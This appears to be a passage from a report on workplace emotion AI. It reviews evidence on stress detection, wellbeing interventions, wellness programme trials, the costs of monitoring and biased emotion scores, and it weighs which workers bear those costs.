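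The bonus schemes in these studies give workers little reward for calming customers. Brynjolfsson's agents earned bonuses for speed and problems solved, and the Chinese debt collectors had targets for money collected. Under schemes like these, an agent who calms an angry customer without saving any time earns nothing extra. None of these experiments tested a bonus for that work.

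## Does wellbeing monitoring make workers better off?

Workers whose pay stays the same could still gain from emotion AI if it made them less stressed, and employers often give this as their reason for buying wellbeing analytics. Researchers have shown that software can detect stress somewhat better than chance, and that people feel a little less stressed after short exercises. They have much less evidence that monitoring improves anyone's working life for longer than a few minutes.

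### How a stress reading could help

Suppose a call-centre agent is close to burnout. Monitoring helps this agent only if the software detects the problem, someone acts on the reading, the action reduces the cause of the stress, and the employer doesn't use the data against the agent.

Wellbeing monitoring can work fairly well at each step and still help very few people. In a hypothetical call centre with 100 agents, 20 are heading for burnout. The software flags 12 of them, and mistakenly flags 16 of the other 80. Managers respond to half of the 12 and fix the problem in a third of those cases. Two agents end up better off, and a good supervisor might have noticed one of them without the software. The employer also has a record of how all 100 agents feel.

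Monitoring is more likely to help call center agents if they see their own readings, because they can then act without waiting for a manager. But an agent alone can only do small things, such as pausing before the next call, and cannot hire more colleagues.

### Detecting stress

Most research on stress detection covers office workers. In *Understanding Behind the Smile of Emotion Workers*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026) collected data for a month at the call centre of a South Korean city government, where 18 of the 24 agents took part. After each call, the agent rated how stressful it had been from one to five on a tablet. A wristband recorded heart rate and steps, a desk sensor measured carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity, and the tablet's motion sensor picked up vibrations from typing. The call centre's system supplied each call's length and topic and the agent's notes. The researchers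 did not use call recordings, because of privacy rules and concerns about customers' consent.

They analysed 7,442 ratings from 15 agents and counted a call as stressful if its rating was above that agent's own average, which was true of about 32% of calls. They tested the model on each agent after training it on the other 14. Given one stressful call and one ordinary call, the best version ranked them correctly about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Averaged over its possible settings, about 52% of the calls it flagged were stressful.

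The call logs were the most useful data. Long calls and long notes tended to go with stress, because agents found it draining to deal with callers who could not explain their problem or would not accept the answer. Vedant Das Swain, one of the researchers, says in NYU Tandon's *Your Call Center Rep Is Emotionally Exhausted* that researchers can learn more about a worker's feelings from the log than they ever could from a wearable. But removing the logs lowered the model's score by only 0.038, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Call centres already have these logs, so they could estimate stress without buying sensors, and agents could not avoid the monitoring by leaving a wristband at home.

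People also show stress in opposite ways. Seven agents said they moved less during a hard call, while five described active responses such as sighing or swearing under the desk. A model trained on everyone's data will therefore misread some people. Training on a person's own calls helped once the model had about 300 of them, but even then, results did not improve for five of the 15 agents.

The researchers also left out two agents who had given nearly every call the same low rating. These agents may have rarely been stressed, or they may not have wanted to report stress. A study can exclude such people, but an employer that introduces the software for all staff will have to decide how to interpret their data.

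Voice data may do better, though the test was different. Bromuri, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Using AI to predict service agent stress from emotion patterns*, trained a model on 363 recorded calls, then ran it for a month in a call centre with 40 agents. It predicted whether an agent was stressed with a balanced accuracy of 80%, the average of its success rates on stressful and unstressful calls. That still leaves many false alarms if stress is uncommon. For example, if 10 calls in 100 are stressful and the model is right 80% of the time on both kinds of call, it catches eight of the 10 and wrongly flags 18 of the other 90, so fewer than a third of its alarms are right.

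Emotional labour makes the problem harder because agents' jobs require them to hide the signals the software relies on. According to Asia Business Daily's *Mental Health of Emotional Laborers Examined Using 'Artificial Intelligence'*, developers had trained earlier models on clearly expressed emotions, so the models were poorly suited to people who have to sound kind whatever they feel. A South Korean team therefore built a new training dataset from customer-service scenarios with working agents.

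Measuring workers' bodies does not settle how stressed they are. Kim, Jung and colleagues (*When Feeling and Physiology Diverge*, 2026) followed 19 South Korean call-centre workers for four weeks and compared their reported stress with their heart-rate variability, the small changes in the time between heartbeats, which tend to shrink under stress. The two often disagreed. One worker had a high physiological stress reading on a day of easy calls, which the worker attributed to Covid-19. The researchers warn against treating heart-rate variability as a direct measure of stress, yet eight of the 17 workers whose data they analysed tended to trust it over their own judgement. Trusting the measurement could help someone who has stopped noticing the strain, but it could also persuade a worker that a miserable week was fine.

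Office workers are easier to monitor because they spend the day at a computer. *Towards Successful Deployment of Wellbeing Sensing Technologies* (Suh, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) describes the four studies behind a stress-support chatbot that Microsoft researchers developed in a project called mWell. The researchers first showed mock-ups to four focus groups of four people each. In the second study, they installed software on the work computers of 50 people for four weeks. It collected data from the webcam, keyboard, mouse, applications, email and calendar, while the workers rated their own stress.

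The best model reached an F1 score of 78%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of stressful moments that the software detects, so it depends on how common stress is. If half of all moments are stressful, software that raises an alarm every time scores 67%. Facial expressions were the best predictor, but workers were least comfortable with the webcam.

All these researchers needed workers' own ratings to train or check their software, which suggests that a worker who wants to keep track of stress may need only a one-tap question. The South Korean city's agents rated every call and did not feel that this added to their workload. Five of the 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed said that rating their stress made them more aware of it, and three said it helped them prepare for the next caller. Software is more useful when people don't answer, or would rather not,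 and in those cases the employer probably wants the information more than the worker does.

### Exercises for stressed workers

Detecting stress does not by itself help a worker, as Koh, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Data-Driven Approaches to Stress Management*, a systematic review of stress-tracking systems. The usual next step is a short exercise, and the third mWell study tested a set of these exercises on 86 office workers over four weeks.

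For half of the workers, the software estimated stress every 30 seconds, and the chatbot suggested an exercise when the estimate passed a set level. The other half scheduled their own exercises in their calendars. The exercises used techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy and took less than five minutes. They could be a video, a written prompt or a short conversation with the chatbot. On a five-point scale, people's stress was 0.34 points lower after an exercise than before it. The drop was slightly larger, at 0.41 points, for exercises that asked people to think through their stress.

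Everyone in the study received exercises, so nobody knows how much of the drop would have happened without them. People are most likely to start an exercise when their stress is at its peak, and somebody who rates their stress at four after a bad meeting will often give a lower number ten minutes later, whatever they do in between. The study also measured stress only around each exercise, so we don't know whether people were less stressed at the end of the month.

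The workers did seem to like the idea. Of those who scheduled their own exercises, 77% wanted automatic reminders, and 70% of those who got reminders thought they were a good prompt to take time out. Others said that frequent messages broke their concentration. In the original account of the experiment, *Design of Digital Workplace Stress-Reduction Intervention Systems*, Howe, Morshed and colleagues (2022) note that earlier stress programmes at work had mixed results because people did not keep using them.

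Call-centre workers have less time for this. Kim and colleagues gave their participants eight exercises to use between calls, including stretching, deep breathing, eating a snack and writing down an angry thought. Reported stress typically fell by 10% to 20%, but the change varied widely between people, and stress sometimes rose. The bodily readings varied even more, from a 50% deterioration to a 100% improvement. Some workers said they had no time to stretch or breathe deeply, and some felt self-conscious stretching in front of colleagues. Seven of the 17 participants liked reflecting on whether a bad call was their fault, the lowest number for any exercise.

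Kim and colleagues do not claim to have measured cause and effect. Workers did the exercise while recovering from their previous call, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

If the exercise takes three minutes and the agent's targets stay the same, the agent has to make up the time elsewhere. An employer could solve this by counting the exercise as working time, which would matter to the agent at least as much as which exercise the software recommends.

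### When the work is the cause

The mWell chatbot estimated stress from emails received, meetings that day, the time of day, facial expression and heart rate. The first three describe a person's workload or working day. An employer can see most of that in a calendar and could cancel meetings, but the chatbot responded with an exercise.

Specialists in work stress divide remedies into changes to the organisation, help for people under stress, and treatment for those who have become ill. Suh and colleagues place software that detects stress in the second group. They acknowledge that lasting benefits may require changes to the organisation, which employers tend to avoid because they are difficult. One person interviewed for the fourth mWell study called the apps "palliative care".

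Cost is part of the difficulty. Suppose a call centre gives every agent five minutes off the phones after each of the day's five worst calls. That takes 25 minutes from an eight-hour shift, so a centre with 100 agents would need about five more to answer the same number of calls. A breathing app is much cheaper than five salaries. It may be enough after one unpleasant call, but it won't do much for someone who has 40 a day.

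Lee and colleagues suggest ways stress data could change the work. Totals for the whole centre could show which kinds of call cause the most strain, or which hours are short of staff. Agents could also press a button that stops new calls for 15 minutes, without telling anyone the reading that prompted it. This would give them more time to recover between calls, and four agents told the researchers that they had too little. But in an office of 24 people, a supervisor will soon know who presses the button most, and agents who worry about this may not press it.

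### How wellbeing data could reach a performance review

A wellbeing tool that works could still leave workers worse off, mainly through function creep, the reuse of data for a new purpose. For the fourth mWell study, *Sensing Wellbeing in the Workplace, Why and For Whom?*, Anna Kawakami and colleagues interviewed 33 people from 12 organisations in the US, Canada, the UK and India, and asked them to imagine how function creep might happen. Eleven had roles that influence whether a company adopts such tools, such as personnel, law and senior management, 11 built AI or sensing products, and 11 were workers or managers whom the tools would monitor.

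The researchers showed each interviewee four short comic strips about software that tracked working hours, email habits, emotions or fit with the job. Each story ended well for the worker, because the researchers took the plots from papers that proposed such technology. The interviewees still imagined many harms as well as benefits.

| Level | Benefits they foresaw | Harms they foresaw |
|---|---|---|
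| Organisation | Finding shared causes of poor wellbeing, evidence for requesting more staff, checks on unfair managers | Using the data to raise profit or improve the company's image, cheap fixes for deep problems, biased conclusions about groups |
| Team | Easier conversations with a manager about overwork | Managers treating wellbeing as a measure of productivity, rivalry over hours, leaks that damage someone's professional image |
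| Individual | Early warning of overwork, support in setting limits | Advice that ignores a person's circumstances, distress when the software contradicts how they feel |

One worker, from a culture where it is shameful to tell a manager about such problems, thought it would help if an app raised the subject first. Another had kept working through typhoid while trying to prove themselves in a new role, and believed a warning might have stopped them earlier.

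The harms mostly came from managers' incentives. Managers have to look after their team and also judge its performance, and the same data are relevant to both. An app that records long hours to prevent overwork also shows the manager who works longest. One worker imagined a manager using this information to award a bonus, unaware that the winner had spent the extra hours chatting with friends. Even a kind manager could cause harm. Another worker feared missing out on an exciting project because a manager had seen their heavy workload and wanted to protect them.

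Once a firm has paid for the software, it can also send the results to another department at almost no cost, and Suh and colleagues suggest that a firm may want to recoup what it spent. The Chinese company whose office cameras Sun studied had left itself this option by allowing "internal management" in its notice to staff.

Interviewees did not expect company rules to prevent this. One person in a governing role thought a company's policy would probably favour the employer, because the employer writes it. Others relied on their company's values, or on a sense of whether a tool felt "creepy", but some pointed out that values can change under a new leader. A builder of AI tools said managers could misuse an app without anyone noticing, because staff had no effective way to complain about a manager to senior staff.

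Nobody in this study was using the tools, so it shows what informed people expect, not how often those outcomes occur. Nearly nine in ten participants worked for organisations with more than 10,000 employees, and all did office work, so call-centre agents or warehouse workers might have different worries. The researchers also think some participants may have been too positive because they mistook the interview for a product test.

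Fear of misuse can make the readings less accurate, even if the misuse never occurs. Lee and colleagues warn that workers who feel watched may manage their emotions for the sensors as well as for customers. An agent who expects a stress score to affect promotion has a reason to rate every call as easy and to sound cheerful all day. The readings then show a calm workforce, which makes it harder to find the people who most need help.

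Researchers disagree about who should see the results. Bromuri and colleagues recommend their voice model to managers, who could use it to monitor agents' stress continuously and link it to customers' reactions. Lee and colleagues want predictions about a person to go only to that person. Employers would receive totals and be banned from using stress estimates to evaluate or discipline staff. Under this proposal, a manager couldn't rearrange work in response to an agent's stress unless the agent chose to disclose it. That limitation seems reasonable given how many of the readings are wrong.

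### An office where staff could see their own data

Staff at a Finnish research institute volunteered for a project that monitored them with air-quality and motion sensors, pressure-sensitive chairs, video cameras, keyboard and mouse trackers, sports watches and heart monitors. They also answered surveys about their emotions and could look at the data collected about them. For *Emotion AI in Workplace Environments*, Piispanen and Rousi (2024) later interviewed nine of the employees and two of the researchers who had run the project.

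The employees welcomed monitoring as long as they benefited from it too. They liked getting information about their mood, wellbeing and efficiency, and one had become more aware of their own ability to work. Some would have accepted more data collection if they had access to the data. Anonymity and a clear purpose also mattered to the employees.

Participants still worried. One saw a big risk if the employer used the data "for some kind of control", and another pointed out that nobody can be sure a privacy notice describes what really happens. Piispanen and Rousi found that trust in the employer and researchers was not enough to remove these concerns, although open communication helped. One of the project's researchers said that participants found it motivating to get answers to their questions, and that referring them to a page of the documentation was not enough.

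The study took place under very favourable conditions. The participants had volunteered, already trusted the institute, knew about European data protection law and in some cases knew the researchers personally. Because the project was research, no manager was waiting for the results. A call-centre agent whose employer buys a commercial product may have none of these advantages, and whether the agent can really refuse is both a legal and a practical question. The interviews covered what people thought of the monitoring, but did not measure their wellbeing before and after it.

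### What trials of wellness programmes found

The best evidence on cause and effect comes from workplace wellness programmes, an older kind of product common in the US that offers health checks, questionnaires, classes and coaching. Like wellbeing analytics, these programmes are based on the idea that an employer can measure a problem in individual workers and prompt them to change, improving their health and reducing the firm's costs.

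Damon Jones, David Molitor and Julian Reif tested a new wellness programme at the University of Illinois and reported the results in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (2019). They randomly assigned nearly 5,000 employees to a group that could join the programme or a group that could not. It included a health screening, an online questionnaire and a choice of activities, with cash rewards for taking part. After more than two years, more people in the group with access had been screened, but the researchers found no significant effect on medical spending, other health behaviour, productivity or how healthy people said they were.

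The trial also showed why earlier studies had been so positive. Employees who chose to take part already had healthier habits and lower medical bills than those who did not, so anyone who simply compared the two groups would have credited the programme with differences that existed before it started. Most vendors' figures for emotion AI have the same weakness or lack a comparison group.

Jones and colleagues point out that the employer might profit even if nobody's health improves. If a programme appeals mainly to healthy people, it could help the firm attract and keep staff who cost less to insure. An emotion AI tool could sort workers in a similar way, by driving out people who dislike monitoring or who score badly.

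Zirui Song and Katherine Baicker found much the same among about 33,000 employees of a US warehouse retailer. For *Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (2019), they randomly chose 20 of its 160 sites to receive a programme on topics such as nutrition, exercise and stress. After 18 months, employees at those sites were about eight percentage points more likely to say they exercised regularly, and about 14 points more likely to say they were managing their weight. Clinical measures such as blood pressure and cholesterol did not clearly differ, and neither did medical spending, absence or job performance.

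Neither trial is a close match for emotion AI. The programmes mostly concerned physical health, which changes slowly, while stress might respond within weeks. They checked people occasionally, whereas software could in principle offer help at the right moment. A few people could also have benefited greatly even though there was no average effect. But screening detects high blood pressure more reliably than a webcam detects burnout, and it still did not make the Illinois staff measurably healthier. An employer that claims greater benefits for emotion AI should have a trial to support the claim.

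William Fleming's *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions* (2024) is closer to this section's subject but uses a weaker method. Fleming used survey data on 46,336 workers in 233 UK organisations to compare people who had used services such as resilience training, mindfulness classes and wellbeing apps with colleagues who had not. Users were no better off on a range of wellbeing measures, except that volunteering was associated with slightly higher wellbeing. Because the survey covered a single point in time, it can't rule out that users were unhappier to begin with, which could make a helpful app appear useless. Self-selection seems to have made the Illinois programme look more effective than it was, but it could have the opposite effect here.

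Wellness programmes can also shift costs from some workers to others. Jill Horwitz, Brenna Kelly and John DiNardo argued in *Wellness Incentives in the Workplace* (2013) that when US employers save money by tying insurance charges to health targets, the savings may come largely from less healthy staff, who are often lower paid. Suppose a firm with 100 employees raises everyone's annual insurance charge by $300 and gives a $500 discount to the 60 who meet a target. Those 60 are each $200 better off, the other 40 are each $300 worse off, and the firm breaks even. With a slightly smaller discount, the firm would profit even if nobody became healthier.

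A bonus for low stress scores or good moods could likewise shift money from people with depression, a difficult home life or the angriest customers to their more cheerful colleagues, even if the firm called it a wellbeing scheme.

Randomised trials of emotion AI that employers supply for wellbeing still seem scarce. One of the closest recent tests, a June 2026 study by Kim and colleagues, had 19 participants and no group without the exercises.

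### Tired drivers

Monitoring has the best chance of helping workers when it is used for safety. *Data on our minds* (2024), a report by Britain's Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), accepts that systems that manage workers using inferences about their emotions and bodies can bring health and safety benefits. A summary of the report by the charity Trust for London gives the example of measuring fatigue to reduce accidents. Existing products include wristbands that track muscle fatigue.

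Fatigue detection avoids several of the problems with reading emotions. A camera in a lorry can check whether the driver's eyelids are closing, which anyone can see, whereas a bored expression might mean many things. A false alarm briefly annoys the driver, but a missed one could lead to a death. The driver, the employer and other road users all want to avoid a crash, so the employer has less reason to ignore the warning.

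A fatigue alarm can wake a driver for a few seconds, but only sleep removes the fatigue. A driver who earns 60 cents a mile and averages 50 miles an hour loses $22.50 by stopping for 45 minutes, unless there is time to make up the distance later. If the employer pays for the stop and relaxes the delivery schedule, the driver is safer and loses no income. If the employer keeps the schedule and records the alarms as evidence of carelessness, the driver is still in danger and also has a disciplinary record.

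Trust for London gives no accident figures, so the size of the safety benefit is unclear. According to the summary, employers often introduce tracking to reduce stress and anxiety, often without consulting staff, and can end up making both worse. Drivers would be well placed to say which routes exhaust them, and a firm could ask them before installing cameras.

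## What does monitoring cost workers, and which workers pay most?

Emotion AI can cause workers stress, take away their privacy, add to their emotional labour, misjudge them and weaken their bargaining position with their employer. Researchers have measured the effect on stress in studies of electronic monitoring generally. Most of what they know about the other harms comes from asking workers.

### What 395 people hoped for and feared

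Corvite and colleagues recruited US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. They first drew 300 people who matched the US population by age, sex and race. They then added 109 at random from a larger pool of people of colour, transgender and non-binary people, and people with experience of mental illness, so that the views of larger groups would not dominate. After removing duplicates and blank or insincere answers, they had 289 people from the first sample and 106 from the second.

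Each person imagined an employer whose software detected their emotions, either from their words and voice or from images of their face. For each kind of data, they rated their comfort with 14 purposes, most of which sounded helpful, such as diagnosing mental illness early. They then described in their own words the benefits and risks they saw for themselves, and the researchers sorted the answers by theme.

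| Benefits people named | Share | Risks people named | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support from an employer who understands their health | 30.6% | Loss of privacy | 50.9% |
| Early detection of a health condition | 15.9% | Employers believing wrong readings | 36% |
| Help with workload and performance | 15.4% | Unfair dismissal, or denial of benefits and promotions | 33.4% |
| Safety at work | 10.9% | Emotions being irrelevant to the job | 20% |
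| Less stigma about mental health | 5% | More power for the employer | 19.7% |
| Less biased judgements | 3% | Bias against particular groups | 15.9% |

About 32% of participants saw no benefit to themselves, even after reading 28 descriptions of mostly helpful-sounding uses. Those who did see a benefit usually said it depended on conditions such as the employer being fair or the software being accurate.

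In their written answers, about 7.6% of people also said they would change how they behaved to suit the software, and 3.5% said they would refuse it, for example by quitting or turning down the job. The survey had no question on this, so these figures count only people who happened to mention it, and the true shares could be much higher. However, people who say they would quit may not do so.

The survey measured opinions about imagined software, so it cannot show how often the feared harms occur. Corvite and colleagues also can't compare a call-centre agent's worries with an accountant's, because they didn't record people's occupations.

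Poll results are consistent with this, although most of the polling covers other kinds of monitoring. In a Pew Research Center poll published in 2023, 61% of Americans opposed employers using AI to track workers' movements, 56% to track when office workers are at their desks, and 51% to record what people do on their work computers. For each use, 22% to 29% were unsure. A 2025 survey by Andalibi and Alexis Shore Ingber asked the US public about emotion AI itself, in several settings, and found widespread discomfort, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Feeling unheard marginalized voices ring out against emotion AI*. Cawley (2026), in *Almost all workers want their employers to legally have to disclose AI*, reported strong demand for a law requiring employers to tell staff about AI monitoring.

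### Control over what the employer knows

People often tell colleagues and managers how they feel, but they choose what to say and to whom. Roemmich and colleagues call this control emotional privacy, and argue that emotion AI removes it by inferring workers' feelings whether or not they want to share them.

Researchers interviewed 15 US workers in 2021 for about 90 minutes each. Six knew that their employer used emotion AI, and five of those six served the public, as customer service agents, a teacher and a healthcare aide. The other nine imagined that their employer had added emotion AI to its existing monitoring. One of them, a social worker, did not object to staff surveys about feelings, because she could decide how to answer. She did object to software that inferred her feelings from her writing or her body's reactions.

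An accurate and flattering reading can still be unwelcome. One teacher said software might show she was really happy, and she did not think anybody needed to know that either.

Losing this control can also do practical harm. A healthcare aide described a pregnant colleague whose employer used emotion AI on conversations with patients. The software picked up her negative mood, and when the employer raised it with her, she felt she had to reveal the pregnancy to explain it. The employer then told her to improve or leave, and she eventually left. The account is second-hand and one-sided, but the software seems to have read her mood correctly, and she was harmed because she had to explain it.

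### Having to perform all day

Software that scores every call takes away the short rests agents used to get when they stopped putting on the expected emotions with an easy-going caller or while looking up an account.

In interviews by Roemmich and colleagues, workers who had experienced emotion AI described it as a way of enforcing cheerfulness. When the software rated one customer service agent as not perky enough, she got a message urging her to smile more. A teacher whose employer analysed her face and voice during online lessons learned to lower her tone and control her expression, partly so that the software would not show that she disagreed with an automated lesson plan. Managers warned teachers that they might not be rehired if they did not express themselves in the right way.

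That teacher also said she felt she was not allowed to have negative feelings at work, even if she hid them well, because a single bad day might lead to an investigation. Workers who believe the software can detect surface acting have to use deep acting for the software as well as for customers.

Andalibi points out in The Conversation that workers make this effort whether or not the software is accurate, either to hide their feelings or to avoid being misread. One disabled participant in the Corvite survey expected to spend "a massive amount of energy masking" (imitating the behaviour other people expect), even when alone in an office, and to become distracted and unproductive as a result.

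### Stress, and what the employer gets for it

Researchers have measured stress much better than the other costs, though mostly for older kinds of monitoring, such as call recording and keystroke counting. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled results from 70 samples. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), an early version of a later published paper, pooled results from 73 samples covering 17,512 people.

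Both report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link between monitoring and the outcome. The ranges in brackets show how uncertain each average is.

| Outcome | Siegel and colleagues | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) |
| Performance | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) |
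| Behaviour that harms the employer | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) | – |
| Feeling that monitoring invades privacy | – | 0.34 (0.04 to 0.64) |

These effects on stress are small but fairly consistent. If an employer monitored half of a large workforce, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54 in every 100 monitored workers were more stressed than the typical worker in the whole workforce, compared with 46 in every 100 unmonitored workers. With a correlation of 0.19, the numbers would be 58 and 42.

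Monitoring has close to zero effect on performance. Ravid and colleagues' 2020 version found a small gain on core tasks (0.11), but the published paper, *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2023), found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Siegel and colleagues also found that monitored workers behaved slightly more counterproductively, for example by browsing the internet in working hours. People who feel distrusted may want to retaliate, or employers may monitor more closely where people already misbehave.

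A firm that buys emotion AI to raise productivity should therefore not expect much improvement from monitoring alone, though it could still profit by paying workers less.

Monitoring may help in some workplaces even if it doesn't help on average. In Siegel and colleagues' data, the true correlation between monitoring and performance has a standard deviation of about 0.10 across studies. If the correlations follow a bell curve, roughly one setting in six would have a correlation above 0.09. By the same reasoning, monitoring would reduce stress in about a quarter of settings. Devasheesh Bhave's *The Invisible Eye* (2014) may describe one of the better cases. In its field data, employees had better call quality when monitored assessments were closer together. But frequent assessments may also bring frequent attention from a supervisor, whose help may be what improves the calls.

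Two common features of call-centre emotion AI, feedback and performance targets, seem to make monitoring worse for workers. Siegel and colleagues found that when the monitoring system gave workers feedback, monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress and −0.31 with job satisfaction. Without feedback, the link with stress disappeared and the link with satisfaction was weaker (−0.10). Satisfaction was also lower where workers had performance targets. A tool that prompts agents during calls and gives them a score to reach has both features. The feedback result comes from an exploratory comparison between studies that may differ in other ways, so it is a reason to test such a tool before buying it for everyone, but it does not prove that prompts cause stress.

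The purpose of monitoring might matter too. In Ravid and colleagues' 2020 version, workers had worse attitudes when employers monitored them to judge performance (−0.20) and perhaps better ones when the aim was to develop their skills (0.20). The skills development result comes from only three samples, and its plausible range includes zero. None of the studies of monitoring for skills development measured stress.

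All of this evidence has limits when applied to emotion AI. Half of the studies Siegel and colleagues reviewed date from 2009 or earlier. Many were laboratory experiments with students, which found no link with stress, while studies in real workplaces found a correlation of 0.16. Few if any of the studies covered software that infers feelings. Ravid and colleagues rank monitoring of thoughts, feelings and physiology as the most invasive kind, above tracking location and well above measuring output. If invasiveness increases stress, the averages would understate the stress emotion AI causes.

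### Being misjudged

Emotion AI can misread a worker's feeling, or it can read the feeling correctly while the manager mistakes the reason for it. A production supervisor in Roemmich and colleagues' study said that people often read her face as stoic or upset when she was happy, and she expected software to do the same. An insurance claims adjuster worried more about mistaken reasons. Someone might be upset at work because of bad news about a relative or the death of a favourite television character, and software cannot tell those feelings from ones about the job.

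A call-centre worker told the researchers about a colleague whose performance review included emotion data from video. The data suggested that the colleague was dissatisfied with the job, and management began to doubt the colleague's ability to do it. Even if the reading was correct, many people do good work in jobs they don't much like. Management could look at the colleague's actual work but still let an estimate of satisfaction affect its judgment.

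Being misread by emotion AI was the second most common concern in the Corvite survey. Respondents worried less about the errors themselves than about employers accepting them without checking, since a manager who asks "are you all right?" can correct a misreading in a minute.

### A weaker position in negotiations

In pay negotiations, employers and workers each have information the other lacks. Emotion AI gives the employer more of this information and the worker none. Suppose a call centre agent would stay for $33,000 a year, and the employer would pay up to $36,000 to keep them. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle around $34,500. If the software rates the agent as content and unlikely to leave, the manager can offer $33,000 and expect the agent to accept, which is $1,500 a year less than the agent might otherwise have earned.

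The interviews contain no example of an employer doing this, but they do show the same imbalance in dismissals and complaints. One manager thought emotion AI would help her firm collect "concrete data" to justify dismissing people. She was thinking of a woman the firm had dismissed without cause a couple of years earlier. With the software, the firm could have pointed to a record, whatever its real reasons were.

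Monitoring can also make it harder for workers to complain together. The call-centre worker said that he and his colleagues all thought the emotion tracking was ridiculous but discussed it only face to face, so that the company's systems would not record them. An immigration officer feared that the software could expose officers who disliked changes in policy, who might then lose their jobs.

The same call centre was the only employer in the interviews that had asked for consent, and staff could refuse only by giving up the job. One person did not sign and had to leave.

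### Race and errors in emotion scores

These burdens fall unequally, and the clearest differences are in the software's errors. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial products, Face++ and Microsoft's face service. Face++ scored Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled equally. Microsoft's software scored Black players as more contemptuous when their expression was ambiguous, but the gap closed as the players smiled more. A Black agent monitored by software like Microsoft's would have to do extra emotional labour, smiling more than a white colleague to get the same score.

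Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would stop offering emotion detection in that service. Eugenia Kim, De'Aira Bryant and colleagues tested four commercial systems in 2019 and again in 2020, and reported the results in *Age Bias in Emotion Detection*. All four were most accurate on young adults and least accurate on older adults, with little or no difference between men and women. In Sun's office data, a more recent system overestimated anger in neutral Asian faces.

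Voice and text analysis have similar problems. Allison Koenecke and colleagues found in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020) that five leading speech recognition systems got about 35% of words wrong for Black speakers, compared with 19% for white speakers. Those errors can affect any sentiment analysis that uses the transcript of a call. When Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad tested 219 sentiment systems in 2018 on sentences that differed only in a person's name or sex, most gave slightly different scores depending on race or sex.

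Those results describe the products available at the time, and speech recognition in particular has improved a great deal since. They still show why an employer should test a tool on its own staff, because small differences in average scores can produce large differences in who gets into trouble. Suppose anger scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the employer investigates anyone who scores above 66, which is about 5.5% of workers. If the software adds two points to one group's scores, a difference that would be hard to notice on a chart of averages, the employer would investigate about 8.1% of that group, nearly 50% more.

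Even accurate software would burden some workers more than others. Roemmich and colleagues interviewed two Black women, a customer service agent and a healthcare aide, whose employers monitored their emotions while they dealt with racist customers and patients. The agent had to stay upbeat with people who refused her help once they saw she was Black. A white colleague with the same required score would not have to do this. Both women said they tried to see staying calm as a way to challenge prejudice, which may have helped them cope, but the scores gave them no credit for the harder calls.

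### Disability and mental illness

Workers with disabilities or mental illness may have to work harder to fit the software's norms. They also have more to hide. In the Corvite survey, people with mental health conditions worried that an employer could use the readings to dismiss them, hold back a raise or force them into unpaid leave. Text analysis may penalise them for mentioning a condition. In 2020, Ben Hutchinson and colleagues at Google found that models for detecting toxicity and negative sentiment gave worse scores to sentences that mentioned disabilities, even when the sentences weren't hostile.

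These workers could also gain the most from software that worked. One participant with obsessive-compulsive disorder thought a system might notice a relapse early enough to act on it, and another with bipolar depression hoped to find better ways to cope.

Corvite and colleagues' figures suggest that such hopes were common, especially among people with a marginalised identity, meaning mainly the groups they oversampled. These people made up 82.6% of those who hoped for more support, which works out at about 100 participants, and 71.7% of those who saw no benefit, or about 91. Among everyone else, only about 21 hoped for support and 36 saw no benefit. The groups with the most to fear from a bad employer were therefore also more likely to hope for support from a good one, perhaps because they get too little now.

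### Low-paid and professional staff

Monitoring is no longer limited to low-paid work. In a nationally representative survey of nearly 1,300 US workers, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024) found that automated monitoring affected more than two thirds of them, across pay levels, education levels and occupations. But in service jobs, where friendliness is part of the product, employers can treat a low score for warmth as poor work. A software engineer's employer would have trouble explaining why the score mattered.

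Corvite and colleagues note that racial minorities and autistic people, like the women who hold many of these service jobs, face heavier demands for emotional labour. The manager who wanted data for dismissals also thought emotion AI would help detect "over the top" emotions in women specifically. Under a manager like her, software that was equally accurate for men and women could still do more harm to women, because she would examine their results more closely.

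Workers also differ in how easily they can leave. Corvite and colleagues call quitting or declining a job a highly privileged act. A professional with savings and other offers can leave, and the threat of losing such people may keep the employer from using the software harshly. A call-centre agent with a month's rent saved may have to stay and keep acting cheerful. Professionals can lose something too. The software made it riskier for the teacher and the immigration officer to hold opinions about how to do their jobs.

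### Who minds less, and why

In *My Boss the Computer*, Mantello, Ho and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,015 students from 48 countries at an international university in Japan about AI that screens job applicants and monitors staff. Of these students, 52% were concerned about AI managing them. Men, business students, people with higher incomes and those who thought they knew more about AI had more positive views.

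Attitudes also varied by country. About 64% of Japanese students, 56% of South Koreans and 42% of Chinese students took a trusting view, while 75% of Europeans and North Americans were worried or neutral. Muslim students tended to be the most concerned. Students at an international university are unlikely to be typical of their countries, and few would have had an AI manager. The pattern by income and subject is perhaps more telling, since students who expect to run companies may imagine themselves doing the monitoring.

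People who face prejudice have a different reason to like software, because it might treat them more fairly than people do. Only 3% of participants in the Corvite survey mentioned less bias as a benefit, but one of them, a transgender East Asian woman looking for work, thought software might judge her more objectively than an employer would. In the Pew poll, 47% of Americans thought AI would be better than people at treating all job applicants the same way, and 15% thought it would be worse. According to Construction Dive, White and Asian adults were more likely than others to see downsides in AI monitoring, so the groups most exposed to biased software may not be the ones that object to it most.

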